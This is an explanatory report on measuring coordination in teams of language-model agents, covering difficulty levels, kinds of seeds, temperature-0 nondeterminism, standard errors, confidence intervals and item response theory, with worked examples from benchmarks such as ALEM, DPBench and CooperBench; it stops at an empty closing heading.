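# Evaluating Coordination in Teams of Language-Model Agents: Difficulty Levels, Repeated Seeds and Standard Errors

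## What is measured: teams, difficulty levels, seeds and standard errors

A benchmark for cooperative language-model agents is a set of tasks that two or more agents must complete together, with a rule for scoring the outcome. An agent here is a language model (a program that writes text in reply to text) connected to an environment, so that some of its text takes effect as an action, such as a move in a game or a message to a teammate. Researchers use these benchmarks to compare models and to see how a team's performance changes as its tasks get harder. Usually, a team attempts one kind of task many times at each of several difficulty levels, and the researchers report the average score at each level with a measure of its uncertainty. Very similar tables in two papers can mean quite different things, so the terms need careful definition.

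### Two agents and half a maze each

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) uses mazes to compare how models perform alone and with a partner. In a paired attempt on a 6 by 6 grid, for example, the benchmark's software gives each agent a copy of the map with about half of the squares hidden, but the two copies together show the whole maze. The agents exchange messages in any form they like. They can make only one move at a time, and both must agree on it before it counts. The attempt ends when they announce that they have finished or after 50 turns. Because the messages have no fixed format, a third model extracts the agreed route from the transcript, and the software checks it against the full map.

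An *episode* is one complete attempt, from the first message to the scored outcome. (Many papers call this a "rollout", "trial" or "trajectory".) The *task instance* is the specific maze, including its pattern of hidden squares. A designer can make mazes harder by enlarging the grid or adding walls, and each value of such a setting is a *difficulty level*.

The simplest score is whether the team agreed on a correct path to the goal, and the *success rate* is the share of episodes in which it did. A *graded score* gives credit for partial progress. Davidson and colleagues report one equal to (a − b)/a, where a is the length of the shortest route from start to goal and b is the distance still to go from the last valid position. If the shortest route takes 8 moves and the team stops 2 moves short, it scores (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75. On the same route, a team that never leaves the start scores 0, and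 a team that ends 10 moves from the goal scores −0.25.

Choosing between success rate and graded score can reverse a ranking. A team that always stops 2 moves short on such mazes has a success rate of 0 and a mean graded score of 0.75. A team that solves half of the mazes and never leaves the start in the other half has 0.50 on both measures. Graded scores also help near the *floor* and the *ceiling*, the bottom and top of the scale, where a benchmark can no longer separate teams. For example, two teams that never reach the goal have the same success rate, even if one gets much closer.

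A score for a pair of agents means little without a comparison. The *single-agent baseline* is the score of one agent that has all the information and does the whole task alone. For the maze, Davidson and colleagues ran this baseline in two ways, giving the agent either the complete map or the two half-maps side by side. The half-maps make the closer comparison because the agent then has to combine the same information that is split between the pair. A *reference policy*, which is a trained, scripted, random or human player, also serves as a comparison, and its scores show what the difficulty levels require.

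### Three things that papers call a seed

A computer generates random numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the seed. The same seed yields the same sequence. Papers on agents often report seeds, but the word covers three sources of randomness, and researchers can control some of them much more tightly than others.

The *instance seed* determines which task instance the software generates. For example, instance seed 7 at a size of 6 by 6 always produces the same maze. A researcher can therefore give two teams the same mazes and take the difference on each one, which is a *paired comparison*. Whether a seed can also link the difficulty levels depends on the design. An 8 by 8 maze differs from a 6 by 6 one even when both come from the same seed. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem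 in ALEM, a survival game in which a team explores, mines, trades and fights. A single number between 0 and 1 sets the difficulty, and the same generated world appears at Easy (0.3), Medium (0.6) and Hard (0.9). The layout and the opportunities to cooperate stay the same, but the conditions are stricter at higher settings. For example, more jobs need the whole team, and teammates have less time to finish a job that another agent began.

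A *sampling seed* would fix the random draws a language model makes as it writes. The model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and then draws one, so the same prompt can lead to different replies. With the draws fixed, the agents would in principle repeat their conversation word for word. Most commercial services do not offer this. Anthropic's *Create a Message* lists no seed among its request parameters. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* still lists one but marks it as deprecated, and describes repeatable output only as a "best effort". Cohere's interface does accept a seed, and its documentation states that consecutive requests with the same seed return the same tokens, but warns that updates to the model may break this. With most commercial models, therefore, a fixed seed reproduces the maze but not the agents' conversation.

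The third use of "seed" is for a *repeat of the whole experiment*, which is easily confused with the other uses. In *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) used 100 customer-service tasks to test ways for agents to share records of failed attempts, and labeled that set of tasks "seed 42". Their "second seed" is the same 100 tasks and the same software with fresh replies from the model. They gave the model no seed number in either case, because its interface doesn't accept one. This report calls the episodes in the second seed *repeat runs*, meaning further episodes on the same task instances that differ only through randomness in the models, the serving system or the environment.

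"20 seeds" can mean 20 mazes with one conversation each, one maze with 20 conversations, or 20 passes through a fixed set of mazes. In the first case, scores vary both because some mazes are harder than others and because some conversations go better than others. If all 20 conversations use the same maze, the scores carry no information about other mazes.

### Why temperature 0 does not settle the matter

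Evaluators often try to remove the randomness in sampling by setting the temperature to 0. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of the next token, and at 0 the model should always take the most probable one, which would make a sampling seed unnecessary.

In practice, replies still vary at temperature 0. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran single coding agents repeatedly at that setting and found that scores still differed from run to run. They attribute this partly to the software that serves the models, and list floating-point precision, parallel computation, hardware-specific optimisation and the batching of requests. Computers store most fractions with a small rounding error, so the order of an addition can affect the last digit: on an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives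 0.6. A server that processes many users' requests together may change the order in which it adds the same numbers. This usually has no effect on the reply, but when two candidate tokens are almost equally probable, a difference in the last digit can change which one is chosen, and every later token depends on that choice.

Such a difference has more ways to spread in a team, because one agent's output is the other agent's input. Suppose the first agent mentions in one episode that its coordinates give the row before the column, but leaves this out in a repeat run. The second agent may then read (1,2) as (2,1), and the two will plan routes using different maps of the maze. Davidson and colleagues document this kind of failure. In Kaliyev and Maryanskyy's experiment, the second participant is a simulated customer played by another copy of the model. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy checked a sample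 of opening requests and found them identical byte for byte, but the conversations could still diverge once the simulated customer wrote its first message.

Temperature 0 is also becoming unavailable on newer Claude models. According to Anthropic's migration guide, a request to Claude Opus 5 returns an error if it sets the temperature to anything but the default. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) give a similar warning for Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy ran Claude Haiku 4.5 at temperature 0, so a group repeating their study on the newer model may not be able to use that setting.

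The environment can also add randomness. In ALEM, an agent that attempts a job outside its speciality succeeds with probability one minus the difficulty setting, or 10% on Hard. A seed can reproduce these random draws too, but once the agents behave differently between runs, the same draws apply to different actions.

### From 20 episodes to a standard error

Suppose a team plays 20 episodes at the 6 by 6 level, each on a different maze, and reaches the goal in 14 of them. Its success rate is 14/20 = 0.70. If each success counts as 1 and each failure as 0, the success rate is the mean of the 20 scores.

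The *standard deviation* measures how widely the individual scores spread around that mean. Fourteen scores lie 0.30 above it and six lie 0.70 below it. The average squared distance is (14 × 0.30² + 6 × 0.70²)/20 = 0.21, and the standard deviation is its square root, 0.46. When every score is 0 or 1, the formula simplifies to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. Running more episodes would not shrink the standard deviation towards zero, because it measures how much episodes differ from one another.

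The *standard error* measures how far the estimated mean would typically stray from the true mean if someone repeated the experiment. This does shrink with more episodes, since lucky and unlucky ones tend to cancel out. For independent episodes it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of their number:

standard error = 0.458/√20 ≈ 0.10

Another group with 20 fresh episodes should therefore expect to miss the true success rate by about ten percentage points. The square root makes precision expensive: it takes 80 episodes to bring the standard error down to 0.05. (Many statistical programs divide by 19 instead of 20 when they average the squares, which gives a standard error of 0.105. The difference rarely matters.)

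A *confidence interval* turns the standard error into a range. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the mean, here from 0.50 to 0.90. The 95% means that if the experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true value.

This method works badly for small samples and extreme scores. If the team had solved all 20 mazes, the formula would give a standard error of zero, as if failure were impossible. The Wilson interval, which Kaliyev and Maryanskyy use, corrects for this. It runs from 0.84 to 1 for 20 successes in 20, and from 0.48 to 0.85 for 14 in 20. Tessera and colleagues use a bootstrap interval. In its basic form, the computer draws 20 scores at random from the 20 observed ones, allowing repeats, and takes their mean. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the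 means. The bootstrap suits graded scores because their spread can't be calculated from their mean.

The notation "plus or minus" therefore can't be interpreted on its own. The same 20 episodes could appear in a paper as 0.70 ± 0.46 (standard deviation), 0.70 ± 0.10 (standard error) or 0.70 ± 0.20 (half the width of the 95% interval). The reader also needs to know which observations the quantity describes. Bjarnason and colleagues report a score of 31.4% ± 1.0% for one coding agent, and they state that the 1.0 is a standard deviation over ten complete runs through a set of 500 tasks. The ten observations lie close together because each is an average over 500 tasks. The standard error of the ten-run mean is 1.0/√10, or about 0.3 percentage points, and a 95% interval would extend about 0.7 points to either side. A reader can make these conversions only because the paper gives the type of quantity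 and the number of runs. The standard error of a success rate can be calculated from the rate and the number of independent episodes, but for a graded score the reader also needs the standard deviation.

### A difficulty sweep as a table of cells

A difficulty sweep repeats this calculation for every team at every level. Each combination of team, level and conditions that has its own score is called a *cell*. The following success rates for the maze benchmark are invented and assume 20 episodes per cell, with standard errors in brackets.

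| Team | 4 by 4 | 6 by 6 | 8 by 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of model A | 0.90 (0.07) | 0.70 (0.10) | 0.45 (0.11) |
| Two copies of model B | 0.40 (0.11) | 0.35 (0.11) | 0.40 (0.11) |
| Model A alone, with both half-maps | 0.95 (0.05) | 0.95 (0.05) | 0.75 (0.10) |

The main table for ALEM has the same layout on a larger scale. Tessera and colleagues tested 13 models at three levels. They used 20 seeds per level for models they could run themselves and, because of the cost, 10 for commercial ones. Each cell gives a graded score, the percentage of the maximum achievable reward, with a 95% interval. For comparison, the table also includes trained agents, a scripted player with full knowledge of the game, and a human team.

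Designers disagree about three choices behind such a table, one of which is how to grade difficulty. The columns above grade it by grid size, which the designer controls. A benchmark can also collect realistic tasks and then sort them into levels by how well people or models did on them.

Another question is what counts as one observation. The standard errors above treat every episode as independent. If the 20 episodes were four conversations about each of five mazes, the sample size could be counted as 20 or 5, depending on whether the score is meant to describe those five mazes or mazes in general.

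Model A's team does worse as the mazes grow, but so does model A alone, so it is unclear how much of the team's decline is due to coordination. Model B's team scores about the same at every size. Maze size may not affect it, or some other obstacle may stop it before size matters. The experiment may also be too small to show the change, with a true difference below the *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest difference that an experiment of this size would usually detect.

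## The case for generated tasks with an adjustable difficulty setting

One way to grade difficulty is to write a program that generates tasks and has a setting that makes them harder. The practical advantage is that the tasks never run out, and the scientific advantage is that two levels can be identical except for what the designer changed.

### Why generate tasks by program

A fixed set of test questions becomes less useful over time for two reasons. Models improve until most of them score near the maximum, and the questions end up in the text used to train new models, so a high score may reflect memory. Some designers respond by asking experts for very hard questions and keeping part of the set secret. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) instead generates its tasks, which are business decisions such as assigning workers to jobs, mostly made by a single agent. Each new seed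 produces a new instance, so the researchers could publish the program without revealing future tests. Adding workers and jobs makes the assignment task harder. The researchers drew 12 instances at each of three difficulty levels and ran every model on the same 12 at each level.

A generator can also guarantee that a task has a solution. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants that must agree on meeting times without seeing one another's calendars. Its generator first picks a workable time for every meeting and keeps these times hidden. It then fills the calendars with errands, leaving enough free slots to move errands out of the way, so at least one complete schedule exists. A solver with access to all the calendars then computes the best possible schedule, which gives an exact standard for judging the team's result. Few tasks collected from real offices come with a guaranteed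 solution or an exact standard.

The strongest argument for generated tasks is that the designer can change one source of difficulty at a time. If the harder level differs only in allowing less time, any difference in scores between the levels is due to the time limit or to chance. When a designer instead sorts real software tasks into easy and hard, the hard ones may involve larger programs, rarer programming languages and vaguer instructions, and any of these could explain a lower score.

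### How ALEM makes the same world harder

ALEM, the survival game from Tessera and colleagues, follows this principle closely. A team consists of a forager, a miner and a warrior. At the start of an episode, the program generates the terrain and selects some of the trees, ores, creatures and building sites as shared jobs. In a *handover*, one agent starts the job and another must finish it within a limited number of steps. In a *synchronous* job, two or three agents must act on the same target in the same step. Some synchronous jobs yield nothing to an agent that tries alone, while in others cooperation is optional and a lone agent can earn a smaller reward. The program draws new requirements for each world, so an agent can't rely on a fixed pattern, such as iron always requiring two agents.

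This limits memorisation but doesn't rule it out. ALEM builds on an older game, Craftax, whose crafting recipes a model may have learned in training. Tessera and colleagues therefore gave Gemma-4-31B-it different amounts of instruction on the Hard level. With a full guide to the basic game but no rules for shared jobs, it earned 0.7% of the available coordination reward (interval 0.0 to 1.7). With those rules, plus cues about nearby shared jobs, it earned 8.8% (6.9 to 10.9). Any knowledge of Craftax it had retained therefore helped little with coordination.

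ALEM's difficulty number, called alpha, changes four things:

| What alpha changes | Easy (0.3) | Medium (0.6) | Hard (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a synchronous job needs the whole team | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Handover window, minimum to maximum | 9–17 steps | 5–10 steps | 3–6 steps |
| Chance that a lone attempt at an optional shared job fails | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Chance that a non-specialist succeeds at a specialist's job | 70% | 40% | 10% |

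Each percentage is either alpha or 1 − alpha. The minimum window is 12 × (1 − alpha) steps and the maximum is 24 × (1 − alpha), both rounded up. On Hard these formulas would give 2 and 3 steps, but ALEM uses a lower limit of 3 for the minimum and 6 for the maximum.

The last row has the most visible effect on play. Crafting a pickaxe is the miner's job, and a warrior who tries it needs an average of 1/0.7 ≈ 1.4 attempts on Easy, 2.5 on Medium and 10 on Hard. A team that ignores its roles therefore loses little time on Easy but a great deal on Hard.

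Alpha leaves the map and the number of shared jobs unchanged. A separate switch in ALEM can make the monsters tougher and reduce starting supplies, so survival need not get harder when alpha changes.

Even so, alpha changes several things at once. If a team's score drops from Easy to Hard, the cause may be the shorter windows, the larger groups or the less effective non-specialists. Less effective non-specialists also slow down jobs that need no partner. To isolate the effect of time pressure, a researcher would have to change the handover window and hold the other three rows fixed.

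### Comparing levels on the same worlds

Some worlds are kinder than others. One may have iron next to the starting point, while another puts a lake in the way. If the Easy and Hard episodes use different worlds, this variation adds noise to the comparison. A paired comparison on the same worlds cancels much of it. The following scores, invented for illustration, are percentages of the maximum reward:

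| World | Easy | Hard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 21 | 9 |
| 2 | 22 | 20 | 2 |
| 3 | 15 | 7 | 8 |
| 4 | 26 | 25 | 1 |
| 5 | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| Mean | 21 | 15 | 6 |
| Standard error | 3.35 | 4.44 | 1.87 |

Because there are only five worlds, these standard errors use the version of the formula that divides by 4 instead of 5. If the two columns had come from different worlds, the standard error of the difference would be √(3.35² + 4.44²) ≈ 5.56, nearly as large as the difference. The paired comparison gives a standard error of 1.87 from the same number of episodes, because teams tend to do well on Hard in the same worlds where they do well on Easy.

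Pairing helps a real experiment more when that tendency is stronger. It helps little if chance events in the agents' conversations affect the results more than the map does. Tessera and colleagues report a separate interval for each level, so their main table does not use pairing. A reader who compares two of those intervals may miss a change that the differences on individual worlds would reveal.

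### Other settings a designer can vary

Map size is the most obvious alternative. In *MASBench*, Chu, Yu and colleagues (2026) use 15 by 15 maps for the "Simple" version of a resource-collecting game and 18 by 18 maps for the "Complex" one. They warn that scores on the larger maps need not be lower, because those maps also have more agents and more resources. The labels therefore describe the size of the problem and may not reflect its difficulty.

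For meeting scheduling, Chu and colleagues set the difficulty by the number of solutions instead. Five agents must find a 20-minute window that suits everyone. Simple instances have four or five suitable windows, and Complex ones have two or three. They tested four models on 100 instances per level. With a structured memory and a fixed negotiation procedure, all four did worse on the Complex instances, by 11 to 31 percentage points.

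Zou and colleagues refine this measure by using a solver to count the complete schedules that work, then dividing by the total number of ways to place the meetings. With 16 slots and 5 meetings, that total is 16 × 15 × 14 × 13 × 12 = 524,160, so a task with 5,242 workable schedules scores about 0.01. A lower score means a harder task. The measure is exact, but the solver has access to every calendar and the agents don't, so two tasks with equal scores may require very different amounts of conversation.

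A designer can also vary how closely the agents' actions must be coordinated in time, as ALEM does, or how much the agents need to tell each other. Adding agents is also popular. In *When 20 Agents Fail to Sort*, Yang, Wang and colleagues have agents sort a list when each sees only one segment of it, and success drops sharply as the number of agents grows.

Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, in *CoLLAB*, offer a framework for varying several of these settings. They start from distributed constraint optimisation, a classical type of problem in which each agent controls some of the decisions, each constraint assigns a penalty or a reward to a combination of decisions, and the team looks for the best total. They then add written instructions and messages to turn the problem into a task for language models. They list four dimensions along which such tasks can grow: the form in which the problem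 is described, the complexity of the decisions, the number of agents, and the way agents interact with the environment. They built three environments this way and compared the language models with established solvers. *Colosseum* (2026) adds two environments based on the same type of problem, one about assigning software tickets and the other about transferring hospital patients.

Separate settings show which kind of difficulty hurts a team, but they require many more episodes. Four settings with three values each make 81 combinations, so at 20 episodes per combination, a single team would have to play 1,620 episodes. This is a good reason to bundle several changes into one scale, as ALEM does, even though the result is harder to interpret.

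### When a larger group makes the task easier

The main objection to adjustable difficulty is that a setting that looks harder may not be. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) provides an example, based on a puzzle Edsger Dijkstra introduced in 1965. Philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. At every step, a philosopher can take the left fork, take the right fork, put down any forks or wait. Whoever holds both forks eats and then releases them. If everyone takes the left fork first, nobody can get a second one, a situation called *deadlock*.

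Hasan and BusiReddyGari had copies of the same language model play all the philosophers, with a limit of 30 steps per episode. As a baseline, they also ran a player that picks legal actions at random. The table gives the share of episodes that ended in deadlock when the agents could not exchange messages, with 95% Wilson intervals.

| Player | Episodes per cell | 5 philosophers, all acting at once | 10 philosophers, all acting at once | 5 philosophers, taking turns |
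|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90.0% (74.4–96.5) | 10.0% (3.5–25.6) | 0.0% (0.0–11.4) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% (59.1–88.2) | 16.7% (7.3–33.6) | 0.0% (0.0–11.4) |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70.0% (48.1–85.5) | not run | 25.0% (11.2–46.9) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55.0% (34.2–74.2) | not run | 60.0% (38.7–78.1) |
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25.0% (11.2–46.9) | not run | 0.0% (0.0–16.1) |
| Random player | 30 | 13.3% (5.3–29.7) | 0.0% (0.0–11.4) | 0.0% (0.0–11.4) |

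Gemini did better with ten philosophers than with five, though a designer might well label the five-philosopher game "Easy" and the ten-philosopher game "Hard". It deadlocked in 27 of 30 episodes with five philosophers and in only 3 of 30 with ten. Meals per philosopher per step nearly quadrupled, from 0.029 to 0.111.

The random player's rate fell too, which suggests that the cause lies in the puzzle. This drop alone is weak evidence, because it was only from 4 deadlocks to 0, and a split that lopsided would occur about 11% of the time even if the true rates were equal. But Hasan and BusiReddyGari also mention that the random player deadlocks in roughly 60% of episodes with three philosophers, and a simple calculation also suggests that adding philosophers makes deadlock rarer. At a table of any size, a deadlock occurs only when everyone holds the left fork or everyone holds the right. If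 each philosopher chose a side by tossing a coin, the probability that all of them would pick the same side on the first step would be 2/2³ = 25% for three philosophers, 6.25% for five and 0.2% for ten.

In the turn-taking column, Claude Opus 4.5 did badly because it waited too often (36% of its actions, against 11% for Gemini) and ran out of time, which Hasan and BusiReddyGari also count as a deadlock. The zeros in that column are puzzling. By the stated rule, an episode should also count as a deadlock if some philosophers miss their meal target, but GPT-5.2's groups ate 0.115 meals per step, or about 3.5 meals in 30 steps, which is less than one per philosopher. A rate of zero therefore doesn't mean that everyone ate.

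Hasan and BusiReddyGari then kept Gemini at the five-philosopher table, with everyone acting at once, and changed the messages, the instructions and the memory:

| Change | Episodes | Deadlock rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard instructions) | 30 | 90.0% (74.4–96.5) |
| One round of messages before each action | 30 | 86.7% (70.3–94.7) |
| Three rounds | 20 | 0.0% (0.0–16.1) |
| Five rounds | 20 | 5.0% (0.9–23.6) |
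| Instructions without a stated goal | 20 | 100.0% (83.9–100.0) |
| Added advice to predict what neighbours will do | 20 | 5.0% (0.9–23.6) |
| Added advice to wait a turn or two sometimes | 20 | 0.0% (0.0–16.1) |
| Added rule on which fork to take first | 20 | 0.0% (0.0–16.1) |
| Memory of the last three steps | 20 | 85.0% (64.0–94.8) |
| Memory of the last five steps | 20 | 90.0% (69.9–97.2) |
| Memory of three steps and one round of messages | 20 | 80.0% (58.4–91.9) |

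One added paragraph was enough to remove the deadlocks. The most effective version tells even-numbered philosophers to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left, so they can never all hold the fork on the same side. With this rule the group ate 0.733 meals per step, compared with 0.275 when the advice was to wait sometimes. The standard instructions already name the puzzle and warn about deadlock, so what the agents lacked was a way to act differently from one another. Three rounds of messages also gave them one, but took four to five times as many model calls. A single round did not, and Llama's deadlock rate with one round was 93.3% (78.7–98.2), no better than without messages.

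With 20 episodes, a result of zero is still compatible with a true rate of up to 16%, and Hasan and BusiReddyGari tried most of these changes only on Gemini. The contrast with 90% is far too large for chance, however. "Five philosophers" therefore doesn't describe a difficulty level by itself, because a paragraph of text can make the same table nearly hopeless or nearly trivial for the same model. *The Influence of Scaffolds on Coordination Scaling Laws in LLM Agents* makes the related point that when benchmarks wrap language prompts around existing games, the design of the wrapping can significantly influence the scores. A benchmark's instructions and message rules are part of each level's definition, so they need to stay fixed across a sweep.

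### Checking the order of the levels first

Designers can guard against mislabelled levels by running reference policies at every level before they test a language model. A random player needs no paid model, so a designer can cheaply run 1,000 episodes per level instead of 30. At a deadlock rate of 13%, that cuts the standard error from about 6 percentage points to 1. In the philosophers' puzzle, such a test would have exposed the reversed order.

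Tessera and colleagues tested ALEM in this way with two stronger players. One was a set of agents trained for a billion steps by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). The other was a hand-written program that has full information about the world and controls all three characters. Both earned less on Hard than on Easy, as intended. The trained agents fell from 21.4% to 15.3% of the maximum reward, and the program fell from 31.1% to 11.4%.

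Reference policies can also show that a task is feasible with the information the agents have. In *CalBench*, a simple procedure in which each participant sends the organiser the cost of every slot scheduled all meetings in all 90 tasks. The language models managed between 77% and 93%, so the private calendars alone can't explain their failures. Zou and colleagues report these results by type of cost, not by difficulty level, so the results don't show whether the hard tasks are harder. Simple programs also help to identify teams whose language models add nothing. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), agents must divide goals among themselves, and teams using either of two Llama models took longer on average than a greedy program with no language model.

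But the difficulty order of the levels can depend on the policy the designer picks for the test. In the philosophers' puzzle, ten seats are easier than five for players who act at random. Players who always reach for the left fork first will deadlock immediately at both sizes, and players who follow the odd-and-even rule never deadlock at either. All three are reasonable reference policies, but their results differ. The test is informative about language models only if their mistakes resemble those of the reference policy.

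ALEM has a similar limitation. The trained agents earned none of the reward for building shelters, forges and beacons together, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 7% of it. Because the trained agents never succeed at this on any level, we can't tell from their scores whether building gets harder from Easy to Hard.

Ranking the levels correctly by difficulty also doesn't show why a level is hard. ALEM's hand-written program has no coordination problem because it chooses all three characters' actions with full knowledge of the world, yet its score still fell by almost two thirds as alpha increased. Some of the difficulty that alpha adds must therefore come from the stricter rules, and would remain even for a team that coordinated perfectly.

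## The case for realistic tasks whose difficulty is graded afterwards

A difficulty setting such as ALEM's can only vary the obstacles its designer thought of, and agents that share a real job may fail for other reasons. Some designers therefore write complete jobs like those people do together, and find out afterwards which ones are hard.

### Obstacles that nobody planned

In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked pairs of coding agents to add two features to the same open-source library. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code. The benchmark then merged the copies, and the pair succeeded only if the result passed the tests for both features. Messages between the agents reduced clashes over lines for four of the five models but did not significantly raise any model's success rate. In one failed case, the agents had agreed on who would edit which lines but had never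 discussed what parameter values their code should use. Difficulty levels based on the number of lines both features touch, though an obvious choice, would not have reflected this obstacle.

A realistic task doesn't necessarily need a team, however. *MAC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sampled 50 tasks each from GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair. In both samples, 98% of the tasks were a single piece of work or a series of steps that one agent could do in order. Such tasks can be very hard without testing cooperation. The case for realistic tasks therefore applies only to jobs whose parts depend on one another.

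### Three benchmarks built from written tasks

*MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025), an early design, has six scenarios: writing research proposals, building in Minecraft, diagnosing database faults, coding, bargaining and the deception game Werewolf. The four cooperative scenarios have 100 test cases each. The main results are averages per scenario, without intervals, so they group the cases by subject and not by difficulty. Language models did much of the scoring, including a coordination score for how well the agents communicated and planned. This score can diverge sharply from the outcome. In Minecraft, Llama 3.1 70B had the highest coordination score of the five models (75.0) and the lowest task score (0.21%).

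*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a separate program for each task to check whether the team succeeded. Five people designed 100 tasks in an online role-playing game, for teams of 3 to 20 agents with different skills. In one of the simplest, a lumberjack must cut logs, a woodworker must turn them into sticks, and a wizard must use five sticks and a bead to make a staff. Each agent makes one move per round and can learn its teammates' plans only through chat. Although the setting is a game, the division of labour is realistic.

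The annotators tried each task on two language models and revised it until the agents' own mistakes were the only remaining cause of failure. They also used these pilot runs to set each task's limit at between 25 and 55 rounds, which was meant to be demanding but achievable. Claude Opus 4.5 then wrote 100 variants, for example with more items to craft, longer distances or fewer starting supplies. Of the four models in the main comparison, Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 52.0% on the original tasks and 24.0% on the variants. The other three models' scores also fell, by between two fifths and a half. All four models are small or older, so 52.0% is no guide to how well the strongest current models could do.

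Shu and colleagues give no intervals for these results and do not state how many times each model attempted each task. The whole-number percentages suggest one attempt at each of 100 tasks, which would make the standard error for Gemini √(0.52 × 0.48/100), or about 5 percentage points. They did run Gemini three times on 35 of the tasks, and it solved 19 each time, though they point out that these may not have been the same 19.

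*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) introduces MAMUBench, a benchmark of 74 scenarios in which agents work for different people but share a resource. In the three groups of scenarios, researchers share a budget for running jobs, patients need urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, and friends or colleagues place a joint order or booking. The scenarios vary in team size, how scarce the resource is, and whether the relevant facts arrive together or in pieces. As a baseline, a single agent called the coordinator serves everyone. In the budget scenarios, a team of Claude Opus 5 agents that could exchange messages achieved 30% of the best possible value, while the coordinator achieved 64%.

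Paliskara and colleagues planned 20 episodes for most combinations of model, scenario and type of team, and 50 or 100 in the ordering and booking scenarios. They report 95% intervals, which apply only to the scenarios they tested. They discarded some episodes because of service errors. For the Opus 5 teams in the budget scenarios, they lost 17% of episodes with four users, 21% with eight and 24% with sixteen. The remaining episodes may therefore be less representative for the larger teams.

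### Four ways to grade a finished task

Annotators can label a task's difficulty before anyone runs an agent on it, but they can misjudge what models find hard. An annotator who checked ten of Shu and colleagues' variants considered the difficulty appropriate in nine, yet Gemini's success rate on the full set of variants was less than half its rate on the originals. Automated judgement is also unreliable. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) trained a program to predict difficulty from task descriptions in 17 benchmarks, most of them for single agents. The rank correlation between predicted and measured difficulty was 0.40 when the program had seen other tasks from the same benchmark and 0.23 when it had not, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones.

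Counts of agents or steps are objective and easy to obtain. On 46 coding tasks, Khatua and colleagues found that success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. But a larger team doesn't always mean a harder task. In AgentWorld, 20 agents completed a trading task in 6 rounds, while 7 agents needed 15 rounds to complete a supply-chain task.

A score can also depend on the number of agents because of how it is calculated. MultiAgentBench calculates the share of milestones that each agent contributed to and averages these shares over the team. One agent that reaches all five milestones scores 1, while five agents that each reach a different one score 0.2, although the team has achieved just as much. Zhu and colleagues found that this score fell as they increased the number of agents from one to seven, even though the quality of the final work improved.

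**Human completion time** is independent of the models under test, and Krsteski and Meyer describe it as a gold standard. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which the difficulty measured from models' results rose linearly with the logarithm of human time, so each doubling of human time added the same amount of difficulty. For team tasks, the designer must also decide whose time to measure. One person's time reflects the amount of work but not the effort of coordinating it, while a human team's time depends on how well its members know each other.

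Observed solve rates measure difficulty for models directly. Khatua and colleagues define a task's difficulty as 1 minus the average success of five models working alone. If three of the five solve it, the difficulty is 0.4. They then rescale the values so that the easiest task has 0 and the hardest 1. This measure is fair as long as the same models attempt every task. If only strong models attempted one task and only weak models attempted another, the two could have equal solve rates even though the first was harder.

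### Item response theory

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests, deals with this problem by estimating the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tasks together. Its usual formula for the chance of success is

P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the ability of the team and b is the difficulty of the task, on the same scale. The discrimination, a, describes how sharply the task separates strong teams from weak ones, and exp is the exponential function. If θ = 1, b = 0 and a = 1, the chance is 1/(1 + exp(−1)) = 1/1.368 ≈ 0.73. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is always 0.5. The table shows the chances for a team with θ = 1 on four tasks:

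| Difficulty b | Chance if a = 1 | Chance if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

Nobody observes θ or b directly, so a computer searches for the values that best fit a table of which teams solved which tasks. The table can have gaps as long as enough teams and tasks overlap. Only the difference between θ and b affects the result, so the analyst has to fix the zero point, usually by setting the average ability to 0. Krsteski and Meyer, and Ge and colleagues, use the simplest version, the Rasch model, in which a is 1 for every task.

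In *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of security tasks for single agents, the method's benefit was to place agents and tasks on a common scale. It ranked the agents in the same order as their success rates, because every agent attempted all 250 tasks four times. The strongest group of agents had a predicted 77% chance of solving the task of median difficulty, which puts their ability about 1.2 units above that task's difficulty. An estimated 66 tasks (95% interval 48 to 78) had a difficulty above the best agent's ability.

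The method needs a lot of data. Suppose five teams of known ability attempt a task once each. Even in the best case, where every team has a 50% chance of success, the standard error of b is about 1/√(5 × 0.25) ≈ 0.9. Lowering b by that amount would raise a 50% chance to about 71%. If no team has solved a task, the results set no upper limit on its difficulty. In AgentWorld, no team has solved 27% of the tasks, so solve rates can't rank the hardest quarter of the benchmark.

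### Is difficulty defined by failure circular?

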